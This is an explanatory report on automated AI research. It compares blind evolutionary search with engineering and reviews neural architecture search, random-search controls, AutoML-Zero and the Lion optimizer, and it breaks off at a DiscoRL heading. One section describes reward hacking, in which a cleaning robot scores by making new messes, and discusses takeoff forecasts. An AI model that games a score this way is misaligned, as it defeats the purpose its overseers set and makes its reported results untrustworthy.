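# Automated AI research as a possible return to blind search

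## What is meant by blind search and legible progress

Automated AI research uses AI systems to improve AI. The systems propose changes to a network, a learning algorithm or a training method, run experiments to score those changes, and keep what scores best. If this work consists mainly of trying and scoring vast numbers of variants, would AI development become more like evolution than engineering, and would people still understand the resulting systems?

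For most of the field's history, engineering was the better description. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, wrote in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that people had directly invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm his readers had heard of. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) An automatic process sets the millions of internal numbers in a trained network, but people designed that process and could explain what they were trying to do. Automated research hands part of that design work to a search.

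### The search loop

Such a search repeats a loop of four steps. A proposer generates a candidate from the search space, which is the set of everything it can propose. An evaluator scores the candidate. Selection picks candidates based on their scores, and retention stores them so later proposals can build on them. Natural selection and a team of engineers both fit this description.

| Step | Natural selection | An engineering team |
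|---|---|---|
| Propose | Mutation and recombination alter genes | Someone thinks of a change and expects it to help |
| Evaluate | The organism lives or dies in its environment | The team runs a test or an experiment |
| Select | Fitter organisms leave more offspring | The team adopts the change or drops it |
| Retain | Offspring inherit the genes | The change goes into the code, the design or a published paper |

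In *Where Guesses Come From*, the philosophers Stein and Lipton (1989) divide the biological case into three parts: mutation supplies the variation, the environment selects, and reproduction retains. For computers, it helps to split selection in two, because scoring a candidate and deciding what to keep are separate pieces of code, and either can be badly made.

Evolution and engineering differ most in how they generate candidates and in what they retain. An engineer usually has a reason for trying one thing before another. A team also remembers its failures, with some guess at what went wrong, whereas a lethal mutation leaves no record for the next generation. But engineering also involves trial and error, which Byrnes's own list of what makes up "the usual engineering approach" includes alongside understanding the problem and testing hypotheses.

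How far a search gets also depends on the feedback the evaluator gives. Gary Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, imagines a thief guessing the four-digit PIN of a stolen bank card. A wrong guess gives no hint of the right one, so the thief can only work through the 10,000 possibilities, which takes about 5,000 tries on average. If the cash machine showed which digits were correct, that feedback alone would mean ten tries were always enough. Trying 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888 would reveal every digit, and the thief could enter the PIN on the tenth try. Cziko calls a process cumulative when each round varies the best results of the previous one, and this works only where a partial success earns a partial score.

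### Blindness and its degrees

The word "blind" comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, whose 1960 paper "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" described thinking as a process of trial and selection. This report follows him in calling a proposal blind when the choice of what to try does not depend on what would work, though Campbell never defined the term so exactly. Simonton (2022) points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that the paper offered examples and some criteria instead of a definition, and that Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", which did not catch on. In Stein and Lipton's biological version, the likelihood of a mutation has no correlation with the good or harm it would do the organism.

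A search can be blind without being random, though Simonton admits that he conflated the two in earlier work. A thief who tries codes in order from 0000 follows a regular procedure but has no idea which code is right. Mutation would likewise still be blind if some mutations were far more common than others, as long as the common ones were not the helpful ones.

A stricter reading of Campbell would make nearly every search blind. He discussed Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, an early program for proving theorems in logic, which kept any transformation that made a proposition more similar to the desired result. The online essay *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* disputes an interpretation on which even a program that follows such a rule counts as blind insofar as the rule might be wrong. Every engineer's rules might be wrong too, so blindness in this sense would not distinguish evolution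 from engineering. It is more useful to ask how blind a search is.

Simonton measures how blind an idea is using three numbers between 0 and 1: *p*, the chance that the idea comes up at once; *u*, how useful it turns out to be; and *v*, how much its originator knew beforehand about its usefulness. The closer *v* is to 0, the blinder the idea. The opposite quality, sightedness, is *puv*. Creativity is (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*), so an idea counts as creative only if it is original, useful and surprising. For example, if an idea works perfectly (*u* = 1), had an even chance of coming up at once (*p* = 0.5), and came from someone who had an educated guess that it would work (*v* = 0.5), its sightedness and creativity are both 0.25. One of Simonton's real examples is James Watson's work on DNA. Watson knew that one of four ways of pairing the bases had to fit, but he didn't know which, so *v* was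 about a quarter.

A search can be considered blind if its proposals succeed no more often than random draws from the same search space, and less blind the more its success rate exceeds theirs. Counting successes is much easier than determining what a machine "knew beforehand". One success proves little because it may be luck, but luck averages out over many trials.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a blind proposer's changes helps. When each trial has a probability *p* of success (a different *p* from Simonton's), the average wait for a success is 1/*p* trials, so the blind proposer needs 1,000 trials per gain on average. A better proposer with a success rate of 1 in 20 needs 20. The wait can also be much longer than average. After 1,000 trials, the blind proposer still has a 37% chance of having found nothing, and it needs nearly 3,000 trials to be 95% sure of a success, compared with 59 for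 the better proposer.

Whether the fifty-fold difference matters depends on what a trial costs. If every trial is a training run of one hour, the blind search needs about six weeks of computing for each gain and the better one needs less than a day. If a random change costs almost nothing to generate and a second to test, the blind search needs 17 minutes, and a proposer that spends a minute on each idea is actually slower. Blind search is therefore a perfectly sensible method wherever evaluation is cheap, and close to hopeless where it is not. (The arithmetic also holds the success rate fixed. In practice one would expect it to fall as the search uses up the easy gains.)

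The comparison has to be with random draws from the *same* search space, because people often put most of their knowledge into choosing the space. If experts have narrowed the options to a few hundred sensible designs, picking among them at random may work rather well because of the experts' choices.

Guidance can also keep a search from finding the best solution. Cziko gives the example of a drug for high blood pressure that helps somewhat at a low dose, hardly at all at a medium dose and most at a high dose. A search that starts low and follows every improvement will stop at the low dose, and it can reach the high dose only by a jump that ignores the trend. Simonton makes a similar point about idle tinkering. Nearly all of it is useless, but because the process cannot distinguish good ideas from bad ones, it does not rule out the good ones in advance.

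Stein and Lipton think that most of the rules of thumb that guide a proposer are themselves survivors of earlier blind trials. They describe a chemist puzzled by how a compound behaves. She looks first at what explained the behaviour of similar compounds rather than guessing at random, a rule she owes partly to her earlier experience. They compare such rules to the half-wing of a bird's ancestor, which may have been good for trapping insects long before anything flew. Bickhard and Campbell (2003) generalise the argument in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, a paper completed after Campbell's death. They argue that prior guidance is either an accident or the product of prior selection.

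This is persuasive about origins, and it fits current AI systems well. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, the proposer is a language model, whose guesses draw on text and code that people had already written, tested and corrected. But a search that uses knowledge first gained blindly need not be blind itself. Cziko concedes this when he writes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every mechanism must now work by selection. The number of attempts needed for the next gain depends on the proposer's current success rate, wherever its skill came from.

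### Three senses of "legible"

Progress in AI is legible when humans can understand it. This can mean that people can read the result, that someone can explain why it works, or that people can follow the record of how it was found. Progress can be legible in some of these ways but not others.

Readability is the easiest to check. A page of program code is readable in a way that a billion numerical weights are not. But being able to read something does not mean being able to explain it. Biologists can print out a genome letter by letter without knowing what much of it does. Simonton gives the example of a chemist who finds that a familiar catalyst also works for a new reaction, without knowing why. The practical reason to want an explanation is that such a finding may be a fluke that holds only under the original conditions. Byrnes describes, but thinks unlikely, a more extreme case in which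 an automated search produces a system that contains a whole planning procedure, and the programmers do not know that it plans at all.

The record matters because blind search looks purposeful to anyone who sees only its successes. Stein and Lipton illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A con man writes to a list of gamblers, telling half that a team will win and half that it will lose. He then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the trick with the rest. If he starts with 1,024 names, after five rounds 32 people have seen him be right every time and may well pay for the sixth forecast. A reader who sees only the best of 10,000 automated experiments is in much the same position. If the scores are noisy, chance alone can put a worthless change at the top.

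An explanation can mislead in the same way. Stein and Lipton imagine a scientist who reaches a theory by accident and later invents a justification for her peers. A language model can attach a fluent rationale to any change it proposes. Unless the rationale passes a test of its own, such as correctly predicting where the change will fail, it doesn't show why the change works.

How blind a search is does not determine how legible its results are. Random mutation of very short programs could produce a formula that a student can read and a mathematician can prove correct. A team that knows exactly why it chose each part of its training method may still end up with a network whose workings nobody can understand. Judging a search therefore requires assessing its success rate and each kind of legibility separately.

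### Loops, reward hacking and takeoff

A search that designs learning systems involves two levels of improvement. The inner loop is one system's own learning, such as a program getting better at Pac-Man over many games. The outer loop changes the design of the systems that learn. In Byrnes's comparison with biology, the genome corresponds to the program code, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and evolution corresponds to the engineers who write the code. (Byrnes often uses "outer algorithm" for the training process itself, which is one level below the outer loop described here.) In automated AI research, a machine takes over the engineers' role in the outer loop.

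Both loops are open to reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a robot whose controller has evolved to clean an office. If the robot earns points for each mess it clears up, it may score highest by making new messes to clear up. Selection on the wrong score is enough to produce this behaviour, without any intention to cheat. The problem is hard to avoid because, as Lehman says of predictive models, the accuracy they are trained for is nearly always a stand-in for another goal, such as lending money sensibly and lawfully. An outer loop that keeps whatever raises a benchmark score has the same weakness, which can then affect the design of new AI systems.

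Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its speed and its shape are separate. In a ten-year takeoff, AI could progress steadily throughout, or make little progress for nine years and then jump.

Forecasts of AI progress differ depending on whether people compare it to evolution or to engineering. Natural selection worked on animal brains for hundreds of millions of years, and then one species went from stone tools to spaceflight in a tiny fraction of that time. People who compare AI to evolution tend to expect a similarly sudden and general leap in ability, which some of them call a sharp left turn. People who compare it to engineering expect many smaller gains, which researchers can measure as they arrive and extrapolate with some confidence.

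How blind the search is affects how fast AI improves. If the outer loop stays nearly blind, each gain takes many experiments, and computing power limits the pace. If the proposer is an AI system that improves with every round, its success rate may rise, and the 1,000 trials in the earlier example may fall towards 20. Legibility affects how much warning people would get. A team that knows why the last improvement worked can estimate how much further the idea will go, but if it has only the score, it must wait for the next one. Jeff Clune has argued for letting search build general AI, Byrnes expected people to go on designing the learning algorithms, and Quintin Pope denies that the human leap is evidence of a coming one in AI. Their disagreement is largely about what the outer loop is like.

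## Neural architecture search and the random-search test

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates one part of the outer loop, the choice of a network's layers and how they connect. In their survey *Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) classify NAS methods by their search space, search strategy and way of estimating a candidate's performance. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers put much of their ingenuity into search strategy and performance estimation. Control experiments from 2019 suggest that most of the accuracy came from the search space and the training method, both of which people had designed.

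### A controller, then a population

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started the modern field by training one network to design others. This small network, called the controller, writes out a design one choice at a time. For an image classifier, it picks the height, width and number of filters in each layer, and which earlier layers feed into it. The program builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through the data and measures its accuracy on images it has not seen. An update then makes every choice in that design more probable if the accuracy beats a running average of earlier scores, and less probable if it falls short. Every choice in a good design gets the same credit, even one that had no effect, so the controller needs a great many designs to learn which choices help.

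On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the controller trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs (the chips used for training). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that this took two weeks, which comes to about 11,000 GPU-days. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design, though another version of that design had already reached 3.46%. The second benchmark was Penn Treebank, where a network predicts the next word of a text. The controller could try 15,000 of some 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible designs, or one in four trillion. Perplexity, roughly the number of words the network is choosing between, fell from the previous best of 66.0 to 62.4.

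Zoph and Le also ran random search on Penn Treebank for comparison. The controller's best network beat the best one found by random search, and its top networks were also much better on average. The controller's search was nearly blind at first and became less so as it received scores.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with evolution. The program kept a population of 100 networks. At each step it drew 25 of them at random, copied the most accurate, and usually made one random change to the copy, rewiring a connection or swapping an operation. It then trained the copy, added it to the population and discarded the oldest network, regardless of its accuracy. Each experiment trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days.

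Discarding the oldest networks may keep lucky scores from misleading the search. Training is noisy, so a mediocre design sometimes scores well once, and ordinary evolution would keep that network and continue breeding from it. When every network is removed after 100 steps, a design can survive only if its copies also score well after fresh training. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, though discarding the oldest did help in their test on a toy problem where noise was the only difficulty.

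"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" fairly describes evolution as "random search plus selection". The mutations are blind because earlier results don't influence which change comes next, but the proposals are less blind than random draws because each starts as a copy of a network that did well. In five runs of each method, evolution and a reinforcement-learning controller reached similar final accuracy, with evolution ahead early on, and both beat random search. The winning design, AmoebaNet-A, correctly classified 82.8% of the test photographs on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes. The best human design of similar size in the comparison reached 81.5%.

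The search also produced a pattern that people could check. The surviving designs had more connections running into the output than random designs did, by three standard deviations. Real and colleagues then trained networks with different numbers of these connections and confirmed that accuracy rose with the number.

### Sharing weights and following gradients

Nearly all of that computing went into training networks that the search then threw away. ENAS (Pham et al., 2018) avoids most of this waste by weight sharing. It keeps a single set of weights for all possible designs, and each candidate uses the weights for its parts. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) estimates that evaluating one CIFAR-10 design takes four GPU-hours with full training and about 0.8 minutes with shared weights. ENAS still has a controller that learns from scores,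 but its evaluator is about 300 times faster and proved much less reliable.

DARTS, by Liu and colleagues, runs all the candidate operations for each connection in the network at once, instead of proposing separate networks with one operation per connection. It multiplies each operation's output by a weight, such as 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2, and adds up the results. This is called a continuous relaxation because it replaces a choice between separate options with weights that can change smoothly. The search then uses calculus to adjust the weights in the direction that reduces the error. At the end, it keeps the operation with the largest weight on each connection.

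On CIFAR-10, this took about five GPU-days, including retraining to choose among four runs, and reached an error of 2.76%. An architecture related to AmoebaNet-A had reached 2.55% using 3,150 GPU-days.

A search that follows gradients is no longer blind, since each step is chosen to lower the error. But the gradient is computed for the mixture of operations, and the finished network has only one operation per connection, so a step that improves the mixture may not improve the finished network.

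### The random-search controls

Researchers have used two random baselines, random sampling and random search, and random search is much harder to beat. Random sampling draws one design from the search space and accepts it, so it measures how good an average design is. Random search draws many designs, scores them and keeps the best, so it is a complete search with a blind proposer. Early papers gave random search few designs to choose from. As Li and Talwalkar point out, the ENAS paper compared its method with a single random design, and the DARTS paper used 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10.

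Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search, each with the same search space as DARTS and about as much computing. One version used early stopping, which meant training random designs briefly, giving the best quarter four times as much training, and repeating the process. The computing budget allowed it to try more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. The other version scored random designs with shared weights.

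| Method | Penn Treebank (perplexity) | CIFAR-10 (average error, %) |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29 |

Lower is better in both columns. On Penn Treebank, random search with weight sharing beat DARTS by 0.2 perplexity points, but a second run with different random seeds scored 56.5, worse than DARTS. On CIFAR-10, DARTS's gradient-based search had an error rate about 0.1 percentage points lower than random search, or 0.16 points lower than the average of six random-search runs. Older baselines had made this gap look several times larger.

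One caveat in favour of DARTS is that Li and Talwalkar tuned their random search by hand, changing the length of training and the size of the shared network. With DARTS's own settings, four CIFAR-10 trials of random search averaged 3.45% error at an intermediate stage, against 2.94% for DARTS. On Penn Treebank, random search matched DARTS even before tuning.

The same paper checked the 12 papers that had introduced new NAS methods at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2018 and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Random seeds were missing even where the code was public. One method's perplexity could change by a full point between seeds, so a single published run was weak evidence that one search method was better than another.

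Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an easier baseline, random sampling. They ran each search ten times and compared the results with single random designs trained in the same way. On Penn Treebank, the random designs averaged a validation perplexity of 60.13. ENAS did slightly better at 59.88. DARTS did worse at 60.61, as did NAO, which predicts how well designs will perform, at 61.99. On CIFAR-10, the random designs averaged 96.48% accuracy, and the best method, NAO, averaged 96.86%. A fourth method, BayesNAS, scored below the random designs at 95.99%.

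Such a result could mean that every design in the space is good, or that better designs exist and the searches miss them. To find out, Yu and colleagues built a space of only 32 designs for the language task and trained each one ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. They then compared the true ranking with the ranking that shared weights produced by computing Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was −0.004 for the language task and 0.195 in a space of image classifiers.

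The evaluator's scores had therefore been close to noise. When Yu and colleagues trained the proposers on image classifiers without weight sharing, the searches beat random sampling by a significant margin. Even a good proposer cannot learn from bad scores, so a guided search becomes nearly blind if its evaluator fails.

The broadest of the three controls is by Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. They tested eight methods on five image datasets, training eight searched designs and eight random ones from the same space in each case. Their measure is the relative improvement,

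RI = 100 × (Acc<sub>m</sub> − Acc<sub>r</sub>) / Acc<sub>r</sub>,

where Acc<sub>m</sub> is the average accuracy of the searched designs and Acc<sub>r</sub> that of the random ones. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from −0.48% to +0.74%. Over all 40 combinations of method and dataset the extremes were −3.44% and +2.87%, and 13 of the 40 were negative, meaning that the search had done worse than an average draw.

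Yang and colleagues also showed that designs in the DARTS space differ little in accuracy. They trained 214 random designs on CIFAR-10, and accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. Even a search that always picked the best of these would gain only about half a point over a random draw. When they replaced the available operations with a deliberately poor set, accuracy dropped by just 0.18 points. They attribute this to the hand-made template, which repeats a small block of operations many times in a fixed arrangement. The training recipe mattered even more. Better recipes raised the accuracy of random designs by over three points, whereas the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points.

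These results are good but indirect evidence that human design choices accounted for most of the performance on these benchmarks. All three controls drew their random designs from the human-designed template, so none measured how badly a random network would do without it. AutoML-Zero later came closer to that experiment by searching over basic mathematical operations.

Architecture search can still be useful, despite the results of these controls. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested progressively larger and harder search spaces for recognising and locating objects in images. The results varied by problem, but on some large, realistic tasks the efficient methods gave substantial gains over random search. This fits the earlier findings, since a search can beat random draws if the architectures in the space differ greatly and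 the evaluator can detect the differences. In the popular benchmarks of 2019 the differences were often small, and weight sharing often missed differences that did exist.

### What entered use, and why scaling won

Some products of NAS reached users. Zoph and Le added the building block they had found on Penn Treebank to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford competition to train an ImageNet classifier at the lowest cost, but it was partly a human design, because Real and colleagues had extended the trend of the evolutionary search by hand and then optimised the result for speed.

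Developers of large language models mostly scaled up variants of one human-designed layout, the transformer, instead of searching for new architectures. They tested changes and settings on small models before committing to a large run. The main reason is probably the compute each trial needs. The AmoebaNet search could run 20,000 trials because each took less than four GPU-hours. A developer whose full training run occupies thousands of chips for months cannot repeat it even a hundred times, so any search has to happen on small models.

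NAS had also relied on enlarging networks after the search, and its results show how much this can improve accuracy. The best image classifier that Zoph and Le's controller designed had an error of 4.47%. Its error fell to 3.65%, beating the comparable human design, only after they added 40 filters to every layer by hand. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A from 87 million to 469 million parameters raised its ImageNet accuracy from 82.8% to 83.9%. At the smaller size, it led the best network from the earlier reinforcement-learning search by 0.1 points. If enlarging a network improves accuracy this much without any search, it is a sensible way to spend money.

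Rankings from small trials may not hold for larger models. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs at two different depths and found that the rankings agreed only moderately (tau of 0.54), with some designs moving by as many as 18 places. Small models are more reliable for detecting large effects than for choosing between designs that perform similarly, and almost all designs in the DARTS space performed similarly.

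### Search spaces built by language models

The newest methods automate the design of the search space, which people used to do. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) present AgentNAS, in which a language model designs the space and evolution explores it. The model first examines the data and proposes up to eight networks per round, each with a training recipe. After each round, it receives the scores, summarizes what worked and proposes new networks, up to a total of 160 evaluations. It then divides the best network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each. Finally, the same kind of evolution that produced AmoebaNet searches the combinations, again with at most 160 evaluations.

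AgentNAS beat all the published results in the comparison on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from image classification to the detection of cosmic rays. The clearest gain was in classifying images projected onto a sphere. The expert-designed network had an error of 67.41%, and the best earlier search, a variant of DARTS, had 48.23%. The language model's own design had an error of 45.08%, which evolution then reduced to 38.71%. These are single runs, which is a concern because Li and Talwalkar found that results can vary with the random seed. On seven tasks where the model was not told what the data represented, the best of six conventional NAS methods still won four times.

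The language model's designs alone beat the best published result on 10 of the 17 tasks, so its proposals were far from blind. Its designs improved quickly and then stopped improving. Evolution, whose mutations are random, raised the test score further on 15 tasks, though sometimes by almost nothing. Blind variation was still useful once it had a good starting point and a space of sensible alternatives. The method still relies on human knowledge, since the model learned about architectures from the research literature, but an expert no longer needs to build a new search space for every task.

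Better proposals also mean fewer training runs. In *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), a language model edits a network's code but can change only one part at a time, either which operations the network uses or how it connects them. On one task, in which networks learn to imitate a classic search algorithm, the system trained and scored 57 candidates and was 28.1 times as sample-efficient as an earlier language-model method. The count of 57 leaves out proposals that failed a quick check before training, which makes the model's success rate per idea look higher than it was.

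Some of these systems also keep a readable record. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (King and Leleu, 2026) describes a system that designs networks for different kinds of hardware, from ordinary processors to optical chips. The system's language model keeps a written list of design rules, revises it after each generation using the latest scores, and follows it when making its next proposals. AmoebaNet's population held no such list, so Real and colleagues had to work out the pattern in its output connections themselves.

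## Evolving learning algorithms from basic operations

Neural architecture search changes a network's layout, but people still decide how the network learns from its errors. Three later projects used a search to make that decision. AutoML-Zero evolved whole learning algorithms from school-level mathematical operations, the optimizer Lion came from evolving one step of the training process, and DiscoRL trained a neural network to act as the learning rule. The searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion made random mutations, yet people can read the resulting programs line by line. DiscoRL's search followed gradients, and the network it produced is much harder to understand.

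### Programs from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate as a program with three functions. Setup prepares the program's memory, for instance by filling in starting weights. Predict reads an example, such as an image, and produces a prediction. Learn then receives the right answer and can change anything in memory. For each of several tasks, the evaluator runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on new examples. The program's score is its median result across the tasks.

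The search space contained 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. Real and colleagues chose them by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus, so they included addition, sines, logarithms and matrix multiplication but no derivatives. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which uses derivatives to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. An evolved program could learn this way only if the search built the necessary formulas from these operations.

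The search used the same evolutionary method as AmoebaNet. It started from empty programs and chose each parent in a tournament among ten randomly drawn programs. Mutations were blind and could insert or remove an instruction, rewrite a whole function at random, or change one argument, such as a constant or the memory address that an instruction reads.

To find out how rare working programs are, Real and colleagues generated programs at random and counted those that beat a hand-written reference. For linear regression, where the right answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, about 1 in 10 million succeeded, even though the researchers had made the test easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing each function at the right length. On other simple tasks, the rate was as low as 1 in a trillion. The evaluator could score up to 10,000 programs per second on one processor core. At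 that rate, a single core would need about 17 minutes to test 10 million programs and more than three years to test a trillion.

Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. When the data came from a small neural network, evolution still found a solution, but random search found none. Unlike the NAS benchmarks, where most designs were good, this space consisted almost entirely of useless programs, so evolution's ability to build on small improvements mattered much more.

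The search also rediscovered backpropagation. The training data came from "teacher" networks with random weights. When there was only one teacher, the winning program contained that teacher's weights as constants. With as many as 100 teachers, no fixed set of weights could match them all, and evolution produced a program that learned its weights by backpropagation. Real and colleagues had made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a network like the teachers needs and by fixing the number of instructions in each function.

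They removed most of this help for their main experiment, in which 10,000 processes evolved programs to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on the full-size CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear classifier. This accuracy is modest because the search space could not express convolution, a standard component of image classifiers, but it is still remarkable that blind mutation reached it from an empty program.

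### Working out what the evolved code does

The raw programs were hard to follow because many of their instructions had no effect. An automatic tool first removed the instructions whose results the program never used. Real and colleagues then deleted pieces of code to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted promising pieces into simpler programs to see whether they helped. They compare these tests to the knock-outs and knock-ins that biologists use to find out what a gene does.

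The best program contained several techniques researchers already knew. It added noise to its inputs, scaled every gradient to the same length, and made its predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training. To do the last of these, its Predict function ended by replacing the current weights with the sum, and its Learn function began by putting the current weights back. The swap had no effect during training, when the two functions alternated, but the sum stayed in place during testing because Learn never ran.

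Real and colleagues also looked for code that appeared repeatedly in independent runs, since a useful piece of code should evolve more than once. When programs had only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise inside the network, which helps to prevent memorisation. None of the 30 control runs, with 800 examples, did so. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when it could be longer. (The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step.)

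On tasks with ten classes of image, 24 of 30 runs produced an algorithm that calculated the learning rate from the average of the network's weights, while none of the 30 control runs on two-class tasks did. Real and colleagues could read the code and show that the pattern was not due to chance, but they did not know why it occurred.

Readable code could also be misleading. Some programs set their learning rate to the length of a certain vector only because that length happened to be a good value on the small search tasks. It might not be a good value on larger images, so Real and colleagues had to find such lines by hand and replace them with tunable constants.

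### Lion, an optimizer that people finished

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) applied similar methods to the narrower problem of finding an optimizer, the part of training that determines how far to move each weight once backpropagation has supplied the gradient. Their programs could use 45 mathematical functions. Unlike AutoML-Zero's search, theirs began with a good solution, because the initial population consisted of copies of AdamW, a widely used optimizer designed by humans.

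Good programs were still rare. Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was significantly worse than AdamW. Evolution also beat a search that could change only AdamW's constants, even though that search had four times as much compute.

A trial took up to 20 minutes on one TPU, a chip that Google designs for AI. Each run used 100 of these chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Only 20,000 to 30,000 of them needed a trial, because the rest were equivalent to programs that already had a score. Chen and colleagues ran the search five times and then ran another round starting from the best program, which altogether used about 3,000 TPU-days.

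The trials took little compute because the models were tiny. Real training jobs could be more than 10,000 times larger, and in many runs the programs eventually got worse on larger tasks even as they kept improving on the small ones. Chen and colleagues therefore retested the most promising programs on tasks 10 times larger and then 100 times larger, dropping any that failed to beat the baseline.

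After automatic removal of unused code, the program behind Lion still contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and two running averages that fed into each other. Chen and colleagues simplified it by hand. They dropped the hyperbolic cosine because the program overwrote its result before using it, and they dropped the arcsine and a clipping step because performance was no worse without them. Three other lines squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, which just gives the number's sign, +1 or −1.

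The running averages took a little algebra. With rounded constants, the program combined its stored value *v* with the gradient *g* in two steps:

*m* = 0.9*v* + 0.1*g*

new *v* = 1.1*m* − 0.1*g*

Substituting the first line into the second gives

new *v* = 1.1(0.9*v* + 0.1*g*) − 0.1*g* = 0.99*v* + 0.01*g*,

which is a single average that changes by 1% at each step. (The program's exact constants, 0.899 and 1.109, give 0.997 instead of 0.99, so the published optimizer is not quite the one that evolved.)

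The final rule is short enough to set beside AdamW, leaving out two minor corrections that AdamW makes:

| | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the step | *m*<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>1</sub>)*g*<sub>t</sub> | *u*<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>1</sub>)*g*<sub>t</sub> |
| Other running average | *v*<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>2</sub>)*g*<sub>t</sub>² | *m*<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>*m*<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>2</sub>)*g*<sub>t</sub> |
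| New weight | *w*<sub>t</sub> = *w*<sub>t−1</sub> − η(*m*<sub>t</sub>/√*v*<sub>t</sub> + λ*w*<sub>t−1</sub>) | *w*<sub>t</sub> = *w*<sub>t−1</sub> − η(sign(*u*<sub>t</sub>) + λ*w*<sub>t−1</sub>) |

Here *g* is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The two β values set how slowly the averages change. AdamW divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so it has to store two averages for every weight. Lion stores only *m* and moves every weight by the same amount. If η is 0.0001 and *u* is 0.3 for one weight and −0.0002 for another, the first weight falls by 0.0001 and the second rises by 0.0001, before weight decay.

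Lion's advantage depended on the task. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of one image classifier from 75.5% to 77.4%, but the gain shrank to about 0.7 points when training included randomly altered copies of the images. Language models trained with Lion on 300 billion tokens had no better perplexity than those trained with Adafactor, another standard optimizer, but they did slightly better on later tests. Google adopted Lion for a system that predicts clicks on search ads.

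### Explanations for Lion

Theorists have analysed the simplified rule. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) reports a result by Lizhang Chen and colleagues (2024) that Lion minimises the error while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. These limits follow from the formula. If a weight *w* is larger than 1/λ, λ*w* is greater than 1 and the sign term can offset at most 1 of it, so the weight shrinks whatever the gradient is. In one of the image experiments by Chen and colleagues, λ was 10, which would keep the weights between −0.1 and 0.1.

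According to the same 2025 paper, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly Lion approaches a solution and proved a bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) extends the guarantees to training in which a few gradients are far larger than the rest. Lion plausibly handles these large gradients well, since they can affect the direction of a step but not its size.

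These proofs show that Lion works, but they don't explain why it sometimes beats AdamW. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which discourages a network from memorising its training data. In support, they report that one classifier trained with Lion made more errors on the training images than one trained with AdamW, but fewer on new images. When they replaced Lion's two β values with a single one, a small classifier's accuracy fell from 79.5% to about 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%.

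Researchers agree less about how easy Lion is to use. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, warns that Lion can be very sensitive to learning rate and weight decay because its steps have a fixed size. Chen and colleagues found it less sensitive than AdamW, but they demonstrated this on a single image classifier.

### DiscoRL, a network as the learning rule

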